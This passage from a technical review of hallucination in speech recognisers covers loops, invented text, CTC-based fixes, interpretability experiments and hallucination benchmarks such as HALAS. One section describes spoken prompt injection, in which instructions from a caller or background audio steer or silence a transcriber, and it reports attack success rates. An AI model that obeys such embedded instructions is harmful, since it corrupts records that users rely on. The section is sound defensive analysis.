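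The method can't change a token with a probability above about 0.65, because no other token can then fall within the margin. It therefore can't stop a loop whose next token has a probability of 0.99. It has to choose a different word before the loop takes hold. On Qwen3-ASR, the method changed about 4% of tokens.

The method also never overrides the end token. If the decoder gives that token the highest probability after three words of a long sentence, the transcript ends there. The method can repair a deletion only if it has already changed an earlier word and that change makes the decoder continue differently.

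### How many failures became correct transcripts

Kuang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and real recordings of speech that mixes Mandarin and English. They provoked failures with the mixed speech itself, with a conflicting written instruction, and with a spoken one. For each recogniser, they collected 400 failures of each type from each source, but they left out written instructions for GLM-ASR-Nano, which has no documented way to take them. This gave 8,800 failures in all. A separate language model identified the failures by comparing each output with the correct transcript, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 373 of 400 sampled cases.

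With the margin at 0.60, the method removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the failures, depending on the recogniser. This means only that the checking model no longer flagged those outputs. The researchers then compared the outputs with the correct transcripts again and counted an output as faithful if at most 10% of its Chinese characters, English words and numbers were wrong.

| Recogniser | Failures collected | Removed | Now faithful | Now ordinary errors | Still hallucinated on closer check |
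|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2,400 | 1,177 | 542 | 480 | 155 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2,400 | 931 | 122 | 522 | 287 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2,400 | 976 | 152 | 647 | 177 |
| GLM-ASR-Nano | 1,600 | 913 | 336 | 431 | 146 |

Of the 3,997 removed failures, 28.8% became faithful transcripts and 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors. Only about 13% of the original 8,800 failures became faithful transcripts.

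A misheard word can be worse than an unwanted translation. A reader who only wants the meaning is better served by 会议 ("meeting") than by "eating". But a few misheard words are clearly preferable to text repeated in a loop, or to a model obeying a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

When the method removed a failure, the new transcript was faithful 51.5% of the time on synthetic speech but 17.3% of the time on real recordings, which are the better guide to practical use. On ordinary English and Mandarin speech, the method changed error rates by less than 0.2 points in either direction, so it does little harm when there is no failure to fix. It needs only one pass over the audio, whereas Whisper-CD compares several versions of it. But it has to read the attention weights at every step, and Kuang and colleagues have not yet adapted it to the faster attention software that many products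 use.

The researchers collected failures on purpose, so their test sets do not show how often failures happen. Xie and colleagues provide a rough lower limit from standard test recordings, counting a transcript as hallucinated if it was more than 50% longer than the correct one and shared no words with it. By that measure, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B hallucinated on 0.014% of English clips, 0.018% of Mandarin clips and 0.345% of clips that mixed Chinese and English. GLM-ASR-Nano had a similar rate on mixed speech, 0.315%, while Qwen3-Omni, the kind of general model from which Alibaba developed Qwen3-ASR, reached 1.778%.

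The true rates are higher because this definition misses single translated words, deletions, and loops that begin with words the speaker said. Still, in Qwen3-ASR, mixed speech caused about 25 times as many of these gross failures as English did.

### CTC drafts checked by the language model

Other developers combine the language model with CTC, which keeps the text tied to the audio frames. The joint CTC and attention search of 2017 scored every candidate with both. Saon, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts*, instead use CTC to draft the text and the language model to check it. They used Granite-Speech, whose encoder IBM had already trained with CTC.

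Decoding has up to three steps. First, the CTC layer labels every frame and the program measures how uncertain each label is, using the entropy

Hᵢ = −Σₐ p(a | xᵢ) log p(a | xᵢ)

where p(a | xᵢ) is the probability of label a in frame i. The entropy is 0 when one label is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more labels. If it stays below a threshold in every frame, the draft becomes the transcript and the language model does nothing.

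If any frame is too uncertain, the language model reads the whole draft in a single pass and computes the probability of each token, given the audio and the tokens before it. If every probability exceeds a second threshold, the program accepts the draft. Otherwise, it keeps only the tokens before the first one that fails, and the language model generates the rest one token at a time.

The language model can accept a CTC draft that is plausible but not its first choice. In one recording, a speaker in the European Parliament says "i declare particular interest on this matter". The language model alone wrote "i declare a particular interest in this matter", which is better English. Suppose that after "declare" it gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "particular" 0.3. On its own, it writes "a", but when it checks the draft, "particular" passes the threshold of 0.2, so the "a" is not added. The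 accepted draft still contained "in" instead of "on", so CTC made part of the same mistake.

In the more accurate setting, a version with a one-billion-parameter language model had an average word error rate of 5.58% on eight English test sets, compared with 5.75% for the language model alone, and ran at about the same speed. CTC's check accepted 14% of the drafts and the language model accepted another 47%, which left 39% for the third step. The gain in accuracy depended on the language model's check, because accepting drafts on CTC's confidence alone gave an error rate of 5.75% at best.

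In a faster setting, the system was 4.4 times as fast, but its error rate rose to 6.56%. The difference comes from the entropy threshold. The accurate setting uses a threshold of 0.7, which a frame split evenly between two labels barely passes. The fast setting uses 3.0, which even a frame spread evenly over 20 labels passes, so nearly every transcript comes from CTC alone. With the fast setting, the error rate on French sentences read by volunteers rose from 7.15% to 10.69%.

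Saon and colleagues did not count loops or other hallucinations. An accepted draft cannot contain a runaway loop, but the third step uses ordinary autoregressive decoding for clips on which CTC and the language model disagree, and those clips are probably the most likely to cause loops. The method also requires an encoder that stays fixed after its CTC training, and it works only for transcription.

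They also report that Granite-Speech's language model receives one vector for every 100 milliseconds of audio, while Qwen3-ASR's receives one for every 80. If the versions that Ginjala and colleagues tested use these rates, the amount of compression can hardly explain why Granite-Speech looped and Qwen3-ASR did not, though the way Granite-Speech compresses audio might.

### A CTC gate in a small language model

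Yan, Guo and colleagues at National Taiwan Normal University used CTC to change the audio vectors themselves. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), they first built a plain recogniser from part of Whisper's encoder and SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million parameters. For correct words, the recogniser's later layers attended more to the audio than to the text, while for invented words nearly all the attention in every layer went to the text. Switching off the attention modules changed the probability of the invented words more than switching off other parts of the network.

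Their remedy, AudioSLM, has two additions. A CTC layer estimates which token, if any, each audio vector represents. A small network combines these estimates with the vectors H to produce a gate G, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the language model receives a further transformation of

H + G ⊙ H

where ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. The gate can therefore strengthen the parts of the audio that carry speech relative to the rest. The other addition is a cross-attention layer in every block of the language model. This restores the separate connection to the audio that Whisper's decoder has and that most LLM-based recognisers lack.

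The table shows results on clean audiobook recordings, in per cent.

| Version | Substituted words | Deleted words | Inserted words | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recogniser | 4.78 | 0.63 | 3.69 | 52.01 |
| AudioSLM | 5.20 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 8.69 |
| AudioSLM without cross-attention | 5.37 | 0.66 | 3.50 | 11.96 |
| AudioSLM without the CTC gate | 5.55 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 14.67 |

Yan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as invented words divided by words spoken, and treat invented words as a kind of insertion. A rate of 52.01% cannot fit that definition, because all insertions come to only 3.69%. It may be a share of the inserted words instead. The fall in insertions to a fifth of their former level is easier to interpret. Substitutions rose slightly, so the recogniser invented fewer words but misrecognised slightly more.

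Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the cross-attention reduces insertions and the gate suppresses hallucinations, although they credit each with the other effect. Without the cross-attention, insertions returned almost to the level of the plain recogniser. Removing the gate raised the hallucination rate more than removing the cross-attention did.

Increasing the language model from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 6.58% to 4.69% but raised its hallucination rate from 8.69% to 12.76%. All versions were trained on only 100 hours of speech and are much less accurate than current products. Nobody has shown whether the gate would help a recogniser trained on millions of hours.

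Xie and colleagues at the car maker NIO use CTC earlier, training the encoder to output speech sounds through a CTC layer before connecting it to the language model. They then train the language model with successive frozen copies of the encoder, and finally train the two together. This is meant to prevent the shift from sound to meaning that they measured in FireRedASR. On mixed Chinese and English speech, the hallucination rate was 0.261%, compared with 0.356% without the frozen-copy stage. On English it was 0.007% compared with 0.014%, a difference of one clip on test sets of about 15,000 clips.

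CTC does not protect a recogniser if the language model can still rewrite CTC's output. The system in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, which produced the Portuguese sentence, feeds CTC's output to a language model and prompts it to repeat the text.

### Spoken instructions as a security problem

A decoder that follows spoken instructions may follow them from anyone whose voice is in the recording, including a caller or someone in a video playing in the background. The person who set up the recogniser may never hear the instruction, and the transcript can be fluent while leaving out or changing what other people said. Sound that a listener would not recognise as an instruction can also steer such a decoder, or make it stop before it writes anything, which leaves an empty transcript that looks the same as one from a silent recording.

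*Render Before Reading* (2026) compared the success of hostile instructions given to general audio models as text and as speech. Switching from text to speech lowered the success rate from 27.3% to 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The researchers tested assistants carrying out tasks, so the figures do not carry over to dedicated recognisers.

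A CTC recogniser has no instruction for speech to override, so it would write "please translate" as two words, although altered audio can still make it produce the wrong text. Even when the transcription is correct, the language model that writes the note in an AI scribe may treat a spoken command in the transcript as an instruction.

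## Tracing repetition and guessing inside two recognisers

Most explanations of why recognisers loop or invent words are based on the recognisers' transcripts. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues at the speech technology company aiOla looked for causes inside the networks. They studied Whisper large-v3, whose encoder and decoder have 32 layers each, and the chat version of Qwen2-Audio, which has more than five times as many parameters. They describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper large-v3's. Differences between the two systems should therefore come mainly from what follows the encoder. In Qwen2-Audio, that is a large language model.

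### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a network produces vectors and passes them to the next. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains research on these vectors to non-experts, distinguishes methods that only read them from methods that change them. Researchers read the vectors to find out what information the network holds, and change them to find out which of that information it uses.

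Probing is a way of reading. Researchers collect a layer's vectors for many recordings, label each recording, for instance with the speaker's gender, and train a simple classifier to predict the label:

score = W h + b

Here h is the vector, and W and b are learned while the recogniser stays unchanged. If the classifier does well on new recordings, the vectors contain the information. A probe of Whisper's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, although Whisper's transcripts never mention it. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio directly for the speaker's gender, only 87.8% of its answers were right, so a system's output can contain less information than its vectors.

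Patching changes the network while it works. Researchers run it on a reference recording and save the output of one part, such as an attention layer. They then run it on the recording they want to study and insert the saved output at the same place:

ã = (1 − α) a + α aʳᵉᶠ

Here a is the part's own output, aʳᵉᶠ is the saved one, and α sets the strength of the change. At α = 1, the saved output replaces the original. If the transcript changes, that part helped to produce the original transcript. Ablation is simpler and replaces the part's output with zeros. Calm-Whisper used it to switch off attention heads.

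### Stopping loops through cross-attention

To study loops, Glazer and colleagues gathered 102 English and Japanese utterances from Common Voice that tend to make Whisper repeat itself. They had noticed loops when a speaker repeated a word, switched languages or was hard to make out. In one case, a speaker said "hey" ten times and Whisper wrote it hundreds of times.

A layer of Whisper's decoder has three parts: self-attention to the earlier text, cross-attention to the audio, and a feed-forward network that processes the result. The researchers replaced the output of one part of one layer at a time with either zeros or that part's output for a clean recording without repetition.

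Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Together, these patches stopped loops in about 91 of the 102 utterances. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect. Patching one of the 640 cross-attention heads, head 13 in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. No whole number of utterances out of 102 gives that percentage, so it may measure the amount of repeated text. The 78.1% figure is far higher than the 13% for layer 18 because the 13% covers only loops that patching layer 23 had not already stopped.

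The experiment suggests that a loop in Whisper needs a weak connection to the audio as well as the text already written, which the decoder sees through self-attention. Text-only language models, by contrast, loop without any audio. The outputs measured in layer 18 during a loop fit this explanation: cross-attention output was large at first and then declined, while self-attention output rose and stayed high. Glazer and colleagues propose that the decoder first loses its alignment with the audio and then keeps extending its own text. The patch would prevent this by supplying a strong audio signal, even though the signal comes from another recording.

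The two layers are also close to where the decoder settles on a token. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the vectors of every decoder layer as if each were the last. The probability of the token that Whisper finally produced stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply.

The published curves for the attention outputs come from a single loop, however, and the explanation of how it starts is still a hypothesis. The lack of effect from self-attention is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if several layers copy earlier text, the others could continue the loop after one is changed.

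Stopping a loop does not necessarily produce a correct transcript either. The patch carries information about a different recording, so the decoder might stop early or write words from that recording. Glazer and colleagues do not report the error rate after patching. They suggest that developers could adjust these few parts without harming ordinary recognition, but did not test this. They also appear to have identified the best layers and head using the same 102 utterances they report results on, so the effect on other loops may be smaller.

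### Whether the same parts matter in other recognisers

A single head could plausibly matter this much, because few of Whisper's heads follow the speech closely. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) examined the 384 cross-attention heads of Whisper medium and found, for each utterance, the head whose weights best matched the true timing of the words. For 72% of the utterances they took from TIMIT, the best match was one of the same 20 heads. If a decoder relies on a few such heads to track its position in the audio, a fault in one could make it lose its place. But Yeh's group did not study loops, and Glazer's group did not check whether head 13 follows the words.

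The location cannot be the same in every version of Whisper, because large-v3-turbo also loops and its decoder has only four layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23. The two models also loop on mostly different recordings. When Zolkepli gave turbo the clips on which large-v3 had looped, turbo looped on only 17.2% of them.

Repeated speech does not reliably set off loops either. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a sound or word occurs a known number of times. In at least 95% of them, large-v3 wrote no more repetitions than the clip contained. Turbo wrote at least 18 times too many in the worst 5%. Borodin and colleagues found that large-v3 usually wrote too few repetitions, so the speaker who said "hey" ten times is an unusual case for large-v3.

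Glazer and colleagues did not repeat the loop experiment on Qwen2-Audio. Its decoder, like those of most LLM-based recognisers, has no separate cross-attention to patch. Some of these systems loop, as Granite-Speech did in the comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, but transcripts alone cannot show which part of the decoder is responsible.

In the closest test of an LLM-based system, Yan and colleagues found that switching off self-attention had the largest effect on the probability of invented words. This is compatible with the Whisper result, because self-attention in such a system carries both the text and the audio. However, self-attention still had the largest effect after they added cross-attention layers, which had the second largest.

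The two experiments measure different things, so their results may not conflict. Yan and colleagues studied inserted words in general and did not look at loops separately. Their score also ignores whether removing a part makes an invented word more or less probable, so a high score does not show that the part caused the word.

### "White lice" and "white rice"

Whisper can also replace a spoken word with a plausible one. To study such guesses, Glazer and colleagues generated 700 recordings with a text-to-speech program. Each contains an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 recordings (22%) and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36%).

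The decoder contains the language prior, so it is the obvious place to look for the cause. The researchers patched both the encoder and the decoder, using white noise as the reference recording, and counted how often this restored the spoken word.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with the expected word | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
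| Spoken word restored by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Spoken word restored by either | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |

The encoder's layers mix information between the audio vectors, so the vectors for "lice" reflect the surrounding words as well as the sound. Adding noise to one of these layers can improve the transcript, perhaps because it weakens the influence of the other words while the sound still gets through. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also learns which words a speaker is likely to say, and that this can outweigh the sound before the decoder produces any text.

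Part of the effect may have a less interesting explanation. If Whisper gives "rice" a probability of 0.48 and "lice" 0.45, almost any disturbance could reverse their order, wherever it occurs. The researchers patched only recordings that the model had got wrong, so a disturbance could correct a word but never spoil one. Applying the same patches to sentences in which Whisper had written the unexpected word correctly would show how often the patches cause new errors, but the researchers don't report this test.

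They also tried patches throughout both networks, and the table appears to count a recording if any one of them worked, which would give each recording many chances to be counted. The 85% therefore shows that at least one encoder patch can restore the word in most cases, but not that the same patch would repair most errors. For Whisper, 120 of the 136 restored words could be restored by patching either the encoder or the decoder (130 + 126 − 136), so the experiment does not show which contributes more.

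Other evidence supports the idea that the encoder represents meaning. Glazer and colleagues probed it with spoken words from 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries. In the last layer, the probes told two categories apart with 85.6% accuracy on average. The probes may have relied partly on sound, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category to recognise. But shared endings alone do not make a category easy, since academic subjects, which share endings such as "-ology", were harder to recognise, at 73.0%.

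Comparing languages is more convincing, because words with the same meaning often sound different. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) found that the encoder's last layer matches languages by meaning more than earlier layers do. For languages that Whisper does not officially support, such as Javanese, the study tried skipping the last layers to reduce the influence of meaning.

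### Guesses that turn out right

Glazer's sentences were designed to make guessing fail. In ordinary speech the expected word is usually the one the speaker said, so a guess leaves no trace in the transcript. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, found a way to detect this. They replaced a single word's stretch of audio with silence, gave the decoder the correct earlier text, and measured how much less probable the word became:

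contribution = log p(word | original audio) − log p(word | audio with the word silenced)

For words of several tokens, they averaged the difference over the tokens. They called the contribution low if the probability did not fall by more than half. For example, the contribution is low for a word that goes from 0.9 to 0.6, which the recogniser would probably still write without the audio.

Between 33% and 49% of correctly recognised single words had a low contribution, depending on the recogniser. The share was 36% for Whisper large-v3, 34% for Qwen3-ASR and 44% for a newer Granite-Speech model, which had the lowest word error rate of the six systems. The share had no clear relation to the error rate across the six, so a recogniser's accuracy does not show how much it guesses.

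To check the measure, Sailor and colleagues had the recognisers transcribe the silenced recordings freely. Between 76% and 83% of the fifth of words with the lowest contribution still appeared in the transcript, compared with about 1% of the fifth with the highest. Some of the words that still appeared may not be guesses from text alone, because speakers blend neighbouring sounds and the audio on either side can contain traces of the missing word. The test covers only words that the speaker said, so it does not measure how often a recogniser inserts words that nobody said.

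### Transcripts from an unfinished encoder

Stopping the encoder early makes it easier to see what a decoder writes when it cannot use the audio. Glazer and colleagues took the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation and passed them straight to the decoder. They did this for 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues had used the same method on smaller versions of Whisper in *DecoderLens* (2023). The table compares the general pattern for large-v3 with one of their examples for Whisper medium. The stages overlap and vary between recordings.

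| What the decoder writes | Large-v3, encoder layer (of 32) | Medium, encoder layer (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly nothing or punctuation | 0–22 | 1–7 |
| Words or sentences unrelated to most of the speech | 20–27 | 8–12 |
| Repeated phrases | 27–30 | 13 |
| The transcript, sometimes with small errors | 31–32 | 15–24 |

In one large-v3 example, the speaker begins "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an upsetting day. From layer 26, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." It picked up the opening, then completed the sentence without the rest of the audio. Around layer 30, about 60% of the transcripts were loops. One repeated "They worry me", from a sentence that begins "They worry me terribly".

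Langedijk and colleagues warn that an early layer may already contain the right information in a form that the decoder has not learned to read, so the table does not establish that the encoder works out the words gradually. A decoder can also produce tidy output without useful input. In their experiments with a network trained on logic puzzles, the decoder still wrote answers in the correct format when given random noise in place of the encoder's vectors.

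Qwen2-Audio provides stronger evidence that Whisper's decoder is the obstacle. Glazer and colleagues report that it reliably wrote accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers, including some from which Whisper looped. If Qwen2-Audio's encoder is an unchanged copy of Whisper's, the outputs of those layers already contained the words, and Whisper's decoder could not use them.

From earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio usually produced text. In 390 of the 400 recordings, at least one layer produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door", even when the speech was Spanish or Chinese. The researchers think the model memorised it during training from RAVDESS, a collection of emotional speech. Like the sign-offs Whisper produces over silence, the phrase appears when the decoder has nothing usable to transcribe.

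This experiment shows that a decoder can loop or invent fluent text when it receives vectors it cannot use, even if the speech is clear. It does not show how ordinary loops begin, because in normal use the audio passes through every encoder layer.

### Telling speech from non-speech

Whisper invents text for noise even though its vectors distinguish noise from speech. Glazer and colleagues took 400 clips of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds for which Whisper had written coherent words. They trained probes on the decoder's vector at the end of each transcript. The probes classified every test clip correctly in layers 10 to 28, and 99.17% of them in layer 31.

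A probe can find information that the decoder does not use. Whisper's decoder may not use this information partly because only a small share of its training segments contained no speech. Glazer and colleagues suggest running a probe alongside the recogniser to flag text that may be invented. Aparin and colleagues' steering method relied on similar probes of the encoder.

The perfect score probably exaggerates how well such a warning would work. By the end of the transcript, the decoder's vector also reflects the text the decoder has written, and "thank you" is easy to tell from a sentence in an audiobook. The speech and the noise also came from different collections, so a probe could learn differences in how they were recorded. Long pauses within an interview would be a harder test, because the speech and silence would share a speaker, a room and a microphone.

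Glazer and colleagues built another set of probes to predict hallucination in recordings of speech. For each recogniser, they compared 150 perfect transcripts with the 200 that had the highest word error rates, after checking that the two groups had similar text lengths. The best probe of Whisper's decoder was right 93.4% of the time on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%.

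But a high word error rate is a poor proxy for hallucination. Whisper gets only about 2% of the words wrong on the LibriSpeech set they used, so its 200 worst transcripts out of 2,620 probably contain mostly mishearings and misspelt names. When Jasiński and colleagues trained similar probes on transcripts in which people had marked the invented passages, the signal still separated the two groups, but less cleanly.

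## Detecting hallucinations in earnings calls

Jasiński and colleagues tested their probes on HALAS, a dataset that Barański and colleagues in the same Krakow group had compiled. Developers had mostly tested hallucination detectors on noise or artificially damaged speech. HALAS instead contains 3,611 clips of real speech from earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Each clip has transcripts from seven recognisers, and people labelled every invented passage in them.

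### Choosing clips by disagreement

The calls come from Earnings-22, which contains 119 hours of English by speakers from 27 countries, cut into 57,390 segments. To find as many hallucinations as possible, Barański and colleagues ran all seven recognisers on every segment. For each segment, they computed the word error rate between each pair of transcripts, treating one as the reference, and averaged the results. A high average means that the recognisers disagreed, which suggests that the audio is hard to transcribe. The team started with the segments that had the highest averages, and the finished collection contains about one segment in sixteen.

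Ten paid annotators listened to the clips and marked any words with no phonetic basis in the audio. Two annotators worked on each clip independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged by ear alone and often found that the transcripts supplied with Earnings-22 were wrong. The third annotator corrected these transcripts, but could not make out the words in 14% of the clips.

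The recognisers invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. Barański and colleagues warn that these rates do not reflect everyday use, because they chose clips on which the recognisers were likely to fail. Whisper large-v3 invented text or looped in 858 clips, so it made these errors in at least 1.5% of all 57,390 segments.

That minimum is higher than other estimates for earnings calls. Zolkepli's automatic search, which misses fluent text invented during speech, found failures in 0.39% of clips. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* reports a hallucination rate of 0.4% for large-v3 on 1,000 clips from SPGISpeech, another collection of earnings calls. Part of the difference may come from how the calls are cut, since some Earnings-22 segments last only a quarter of a second and may contain just a fragment of a word.

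### Short phrases and rare loops

In the table below, CrisperWhisper is a fine-tuned version of Whisper large-v2. The two Canary models are encoder-decoder recognisers and Parakeet is a transducer, all from NVIDIA. The last column gives the share of each recogniser's inventions that consist of its ten most common phrases.

| Recogniser | Clips with invented text (%) | Clips with loops (%) | Word error rate (%) | Ten most common phrases (%) |
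|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8 | 1.3 | 74.2 | 53 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 59 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4 | 0.9 | 37.3 | 66 |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4 | 0.6 | 41.1 | 48 |
| Canary-1B | 33.6 | 0.9 | 48.5 | 44 |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4 | 3.1 | 110.5 | 34 |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 83 |

CrisperWhisper invented text in half as many clips as large-v2. Its developers fine-tuned it partly on noise without speech, so such training may also reduce invented text on real speech, although they changed other things too. The gap between large-v2 and large-v3 is harder to interpret because Barański and colleagues ran the two models through different software.

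Loops occurred in only 1.1% of clips on average. Each clip was short and had no earlier text from which a loop could spread. The researchers also removed repetitions before they measured disagreement, so their selection method did not favour clips with loops. A few loops can still dominate the word error rate. In one clip of less than half a second, the speaker says "i.e." and Canary-1B-Flash writes "Mr President" over and over. Canary-1B-Flash's word error rate was more than twice Canary-1B's, although it invented text in slightly fewer clips.

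Most of the invented text was short. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and the top thirty made up 75%. "You", "thank you", "okay" and "good" were among the most common, and thirteen phrases appeared in every recogniser's list. Two of these, "ahead" and "question", are routine in earnings calls. Some inventions were longer. When a speaker said "Hello everyone", large-v2 added "and welcome back to my channel".

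Some invented words are correct guesses. In one 0.36-second clip, the annotators heard only "good", though according to the supplied transcript the speaker says "Good afternoon" at that point. All four versions of Whisper, and Parakeet, wrote "Good afternoon", and the annotators marked "afternoon" as invented. This fits their definition, since the word cannot have come from the audio in the clip, but a reader of the full transcript would see no error.

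Other labels are open to doubt. The supplied transcript of one clip reads "Andri, please", but six of the seven recognisers wrote "thank you" at the end. They may have learned the same pattern of how people talk on such calls, or the audio may contain a sound that resembles the phrase.

To estimate how much harm the inventions could do, Barański and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate each one as minor, moderate or severe. More than a quarter of the inventions were severe for Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and large-v3, and more than 38% for large-v2 and the Canary models. GPT-4o mini rated each case five times and usually gave the same answer, so its ratings are consistent, but people might not agree with them.

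### A transducer that invents words

Parakeet invented text in more clips than any other recogniser except large-v2, so moving through the audio frame by frame does not prevent hallucination. But Parakeet looped in only about seven of the 3,611 clips, fewer than any of the other six recognisers.

The transducer's design can account for both results. Parakeet conditions on the text it has already written, which gives it a language prior that can make "okay" more probable than a blank when a sound is unclear. It also predicts how far to move through the audio after each token, which makes it unlikely to repeat a phrase over the same stretch. Its inventions were accordingly the most uniform, with ten phrases making up 83% of them.

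Parakeet could also have learned its invented phrases from Whisper. Zolkepli notes that NVIDIA trained later versions of Parakeet and Canary on Granary, a collection transcribed by other models, including Whisper. A filter removed known hallucinations from these transcripts, but Zolkepli argues that this only hides the fault, because the new recogniser is never trained on an example in which silence should produce no text. However, HALAS covers earlier versions, and Parakeet's invented phrases resembled Whisper's only moderately, while those of the OpenAI versions of Whisper closely resembled one another. Copying is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

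HALAS includes no CTC recogniser. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* tested two, based on the speech encoders Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and measured the share of clips with a hallucination. The table compares them with large-v3. Each cell gives the word error rate, then the hallucination rate, both in per cent.

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | Wav2Vec2 (CTC) | HuBERT (CTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
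| Audiobooks | 2.2 / 0.3 | 6.5 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 0.1 |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | 3.4 / 0.4 | 19.6 / 1.0 | 12.4 / 1.4 |
| Conversations from YouTube | 15.5 / 7.9 | 43.4 / 6.2 | 21.3 / 2.4 |
| Meetings | 23.4 / 10.1 | 53.0 / 22.7 | 44.4 / 29.5 |

The CTC recognisers made many more errors than Whisper, but on earnings calls and conversations a smaller share of their errors counted as hallucination. Their high hallucination rates on meetings do not show that they wrote fluent sentences nobody said, because a language model judged the transcripts from text alone and could have mistaken a string of badly misheard words for invention. The claim that CTC avoids hallucination is therefore best supported for loops and long, fluent inventions.

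### Inventions behind a low word error rate

Some transcripts in HALAS contained invented text even though their word error rate was only 6.25%. The error rates of transcripts with and without invented text overlapped so much that no threshold separated the two groups well.

Similar word error rates can also hide different hallucination rates across whole sets of recordings. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* used GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the reference and decide whether it contained a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same word error rate on court recordings (18.8%) as on mock medical consultations (19.2%), but its hallucination rate was 15.4% on the court recordings and 4.5% on the consultations. On the SPGISpeech earnings calls, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 4.6%, close to Whisper large-v2's 4.3%,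 but it hallucinated in 2.7% of clips, compared with 0.8% for Whisper large-v2.

A high word error rate can also be a false alarm. An air traffic controller said "lufthansa four three nine three descend to flight level two seven zero". Whisper medium wrote the numbers as digits, which gave a rate of 75%, but the judge found no error.

To check GPT-4o mini as a judge, the researchers had people classify 500 difficult transcripts, most of them real and some deliberately mismatched. Two people agreed on 71% of them, while a person and GPT-4o mini agreed on 60%. GPT-4o mini agreed more often with another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), than with people, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right. A rule taken from Frieske and Shi, based on word error rate, similarity of meaning and fluency, agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 10%.

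Another approach is to score the kinds of damage separately. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, present SHALLOW, which gives each transcript four scores. The lexical score counts wrong words but weights inserted ones most heavily:

LF = 0.5 rᵢ + 0.3 rₛ + 0.2 r_d

Here rᵢ, rₛ and r_d are the numbers of inserted, substituted and deleted words, each divided by the total number of words. The phonetic score measures how different the two texts would sound, and the morphological score covers grammar, spelling and sentence structure. The semantic score uses language models to compare meaning in short stretches and across the whole sentence.

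In one medical example, the speaker says "i can not rotate my neck" and the recogniser drops the "not". The word error rate is about 17% and the lexical score is 3.3 out of 100, but the semantic score is 60.8. When the recogniser writes "lightheaded" as "light headed" in a three-word sentence, the word error rate is 67% but the semantic score is only 8.5.

Koudounas and colleagues define hallucination as fluent text unrelated to the speech, but their SHALLOW scores also rise with mishearings and grammatical slips. Neither "i bent to the retirement party" for "went" nor the dropped "not" would count as a hallucination in HALAS. Averaged over ten collections of recordings, Parakeet did better than large-v3 on all four SHALLOW scores, although it invented text in more of the HALAS clips. The definition affects this comparison, but it may not be the only reason for the difference, because the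 recordings differ too.

| | Compared with | Mishearings that change the meaning | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | The audio | Not hallucination | Hallucination, with a separate label |
| *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* | A reference text | Can count as hallucination | Another kind of error |
| Koudounas and colleagues | A reference text | Raise the semantic score | Raise the lexical score |

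The "Good afternoon" clip shows the difference. Compared with the transcript supplied with Earnings-22, it contains no error at all.

Koudounas and colleagues checked that their four scores respond to different errors by having GPT-4o write 1,050 pairs of correct and faulty sentences. This did not test whether the scores find the transcripts that listeners would call hallucinated. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use the scores as labels. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the semantic score to identify hallucinations by LLM-based recognisers, so it too measures changes of meaning, whatever their cause.

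### Scoring a detector

A detector that flags suspicious transcripts can miss an invention or raise a false alarm. Recall is the share of transcripts with inventions that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines them:

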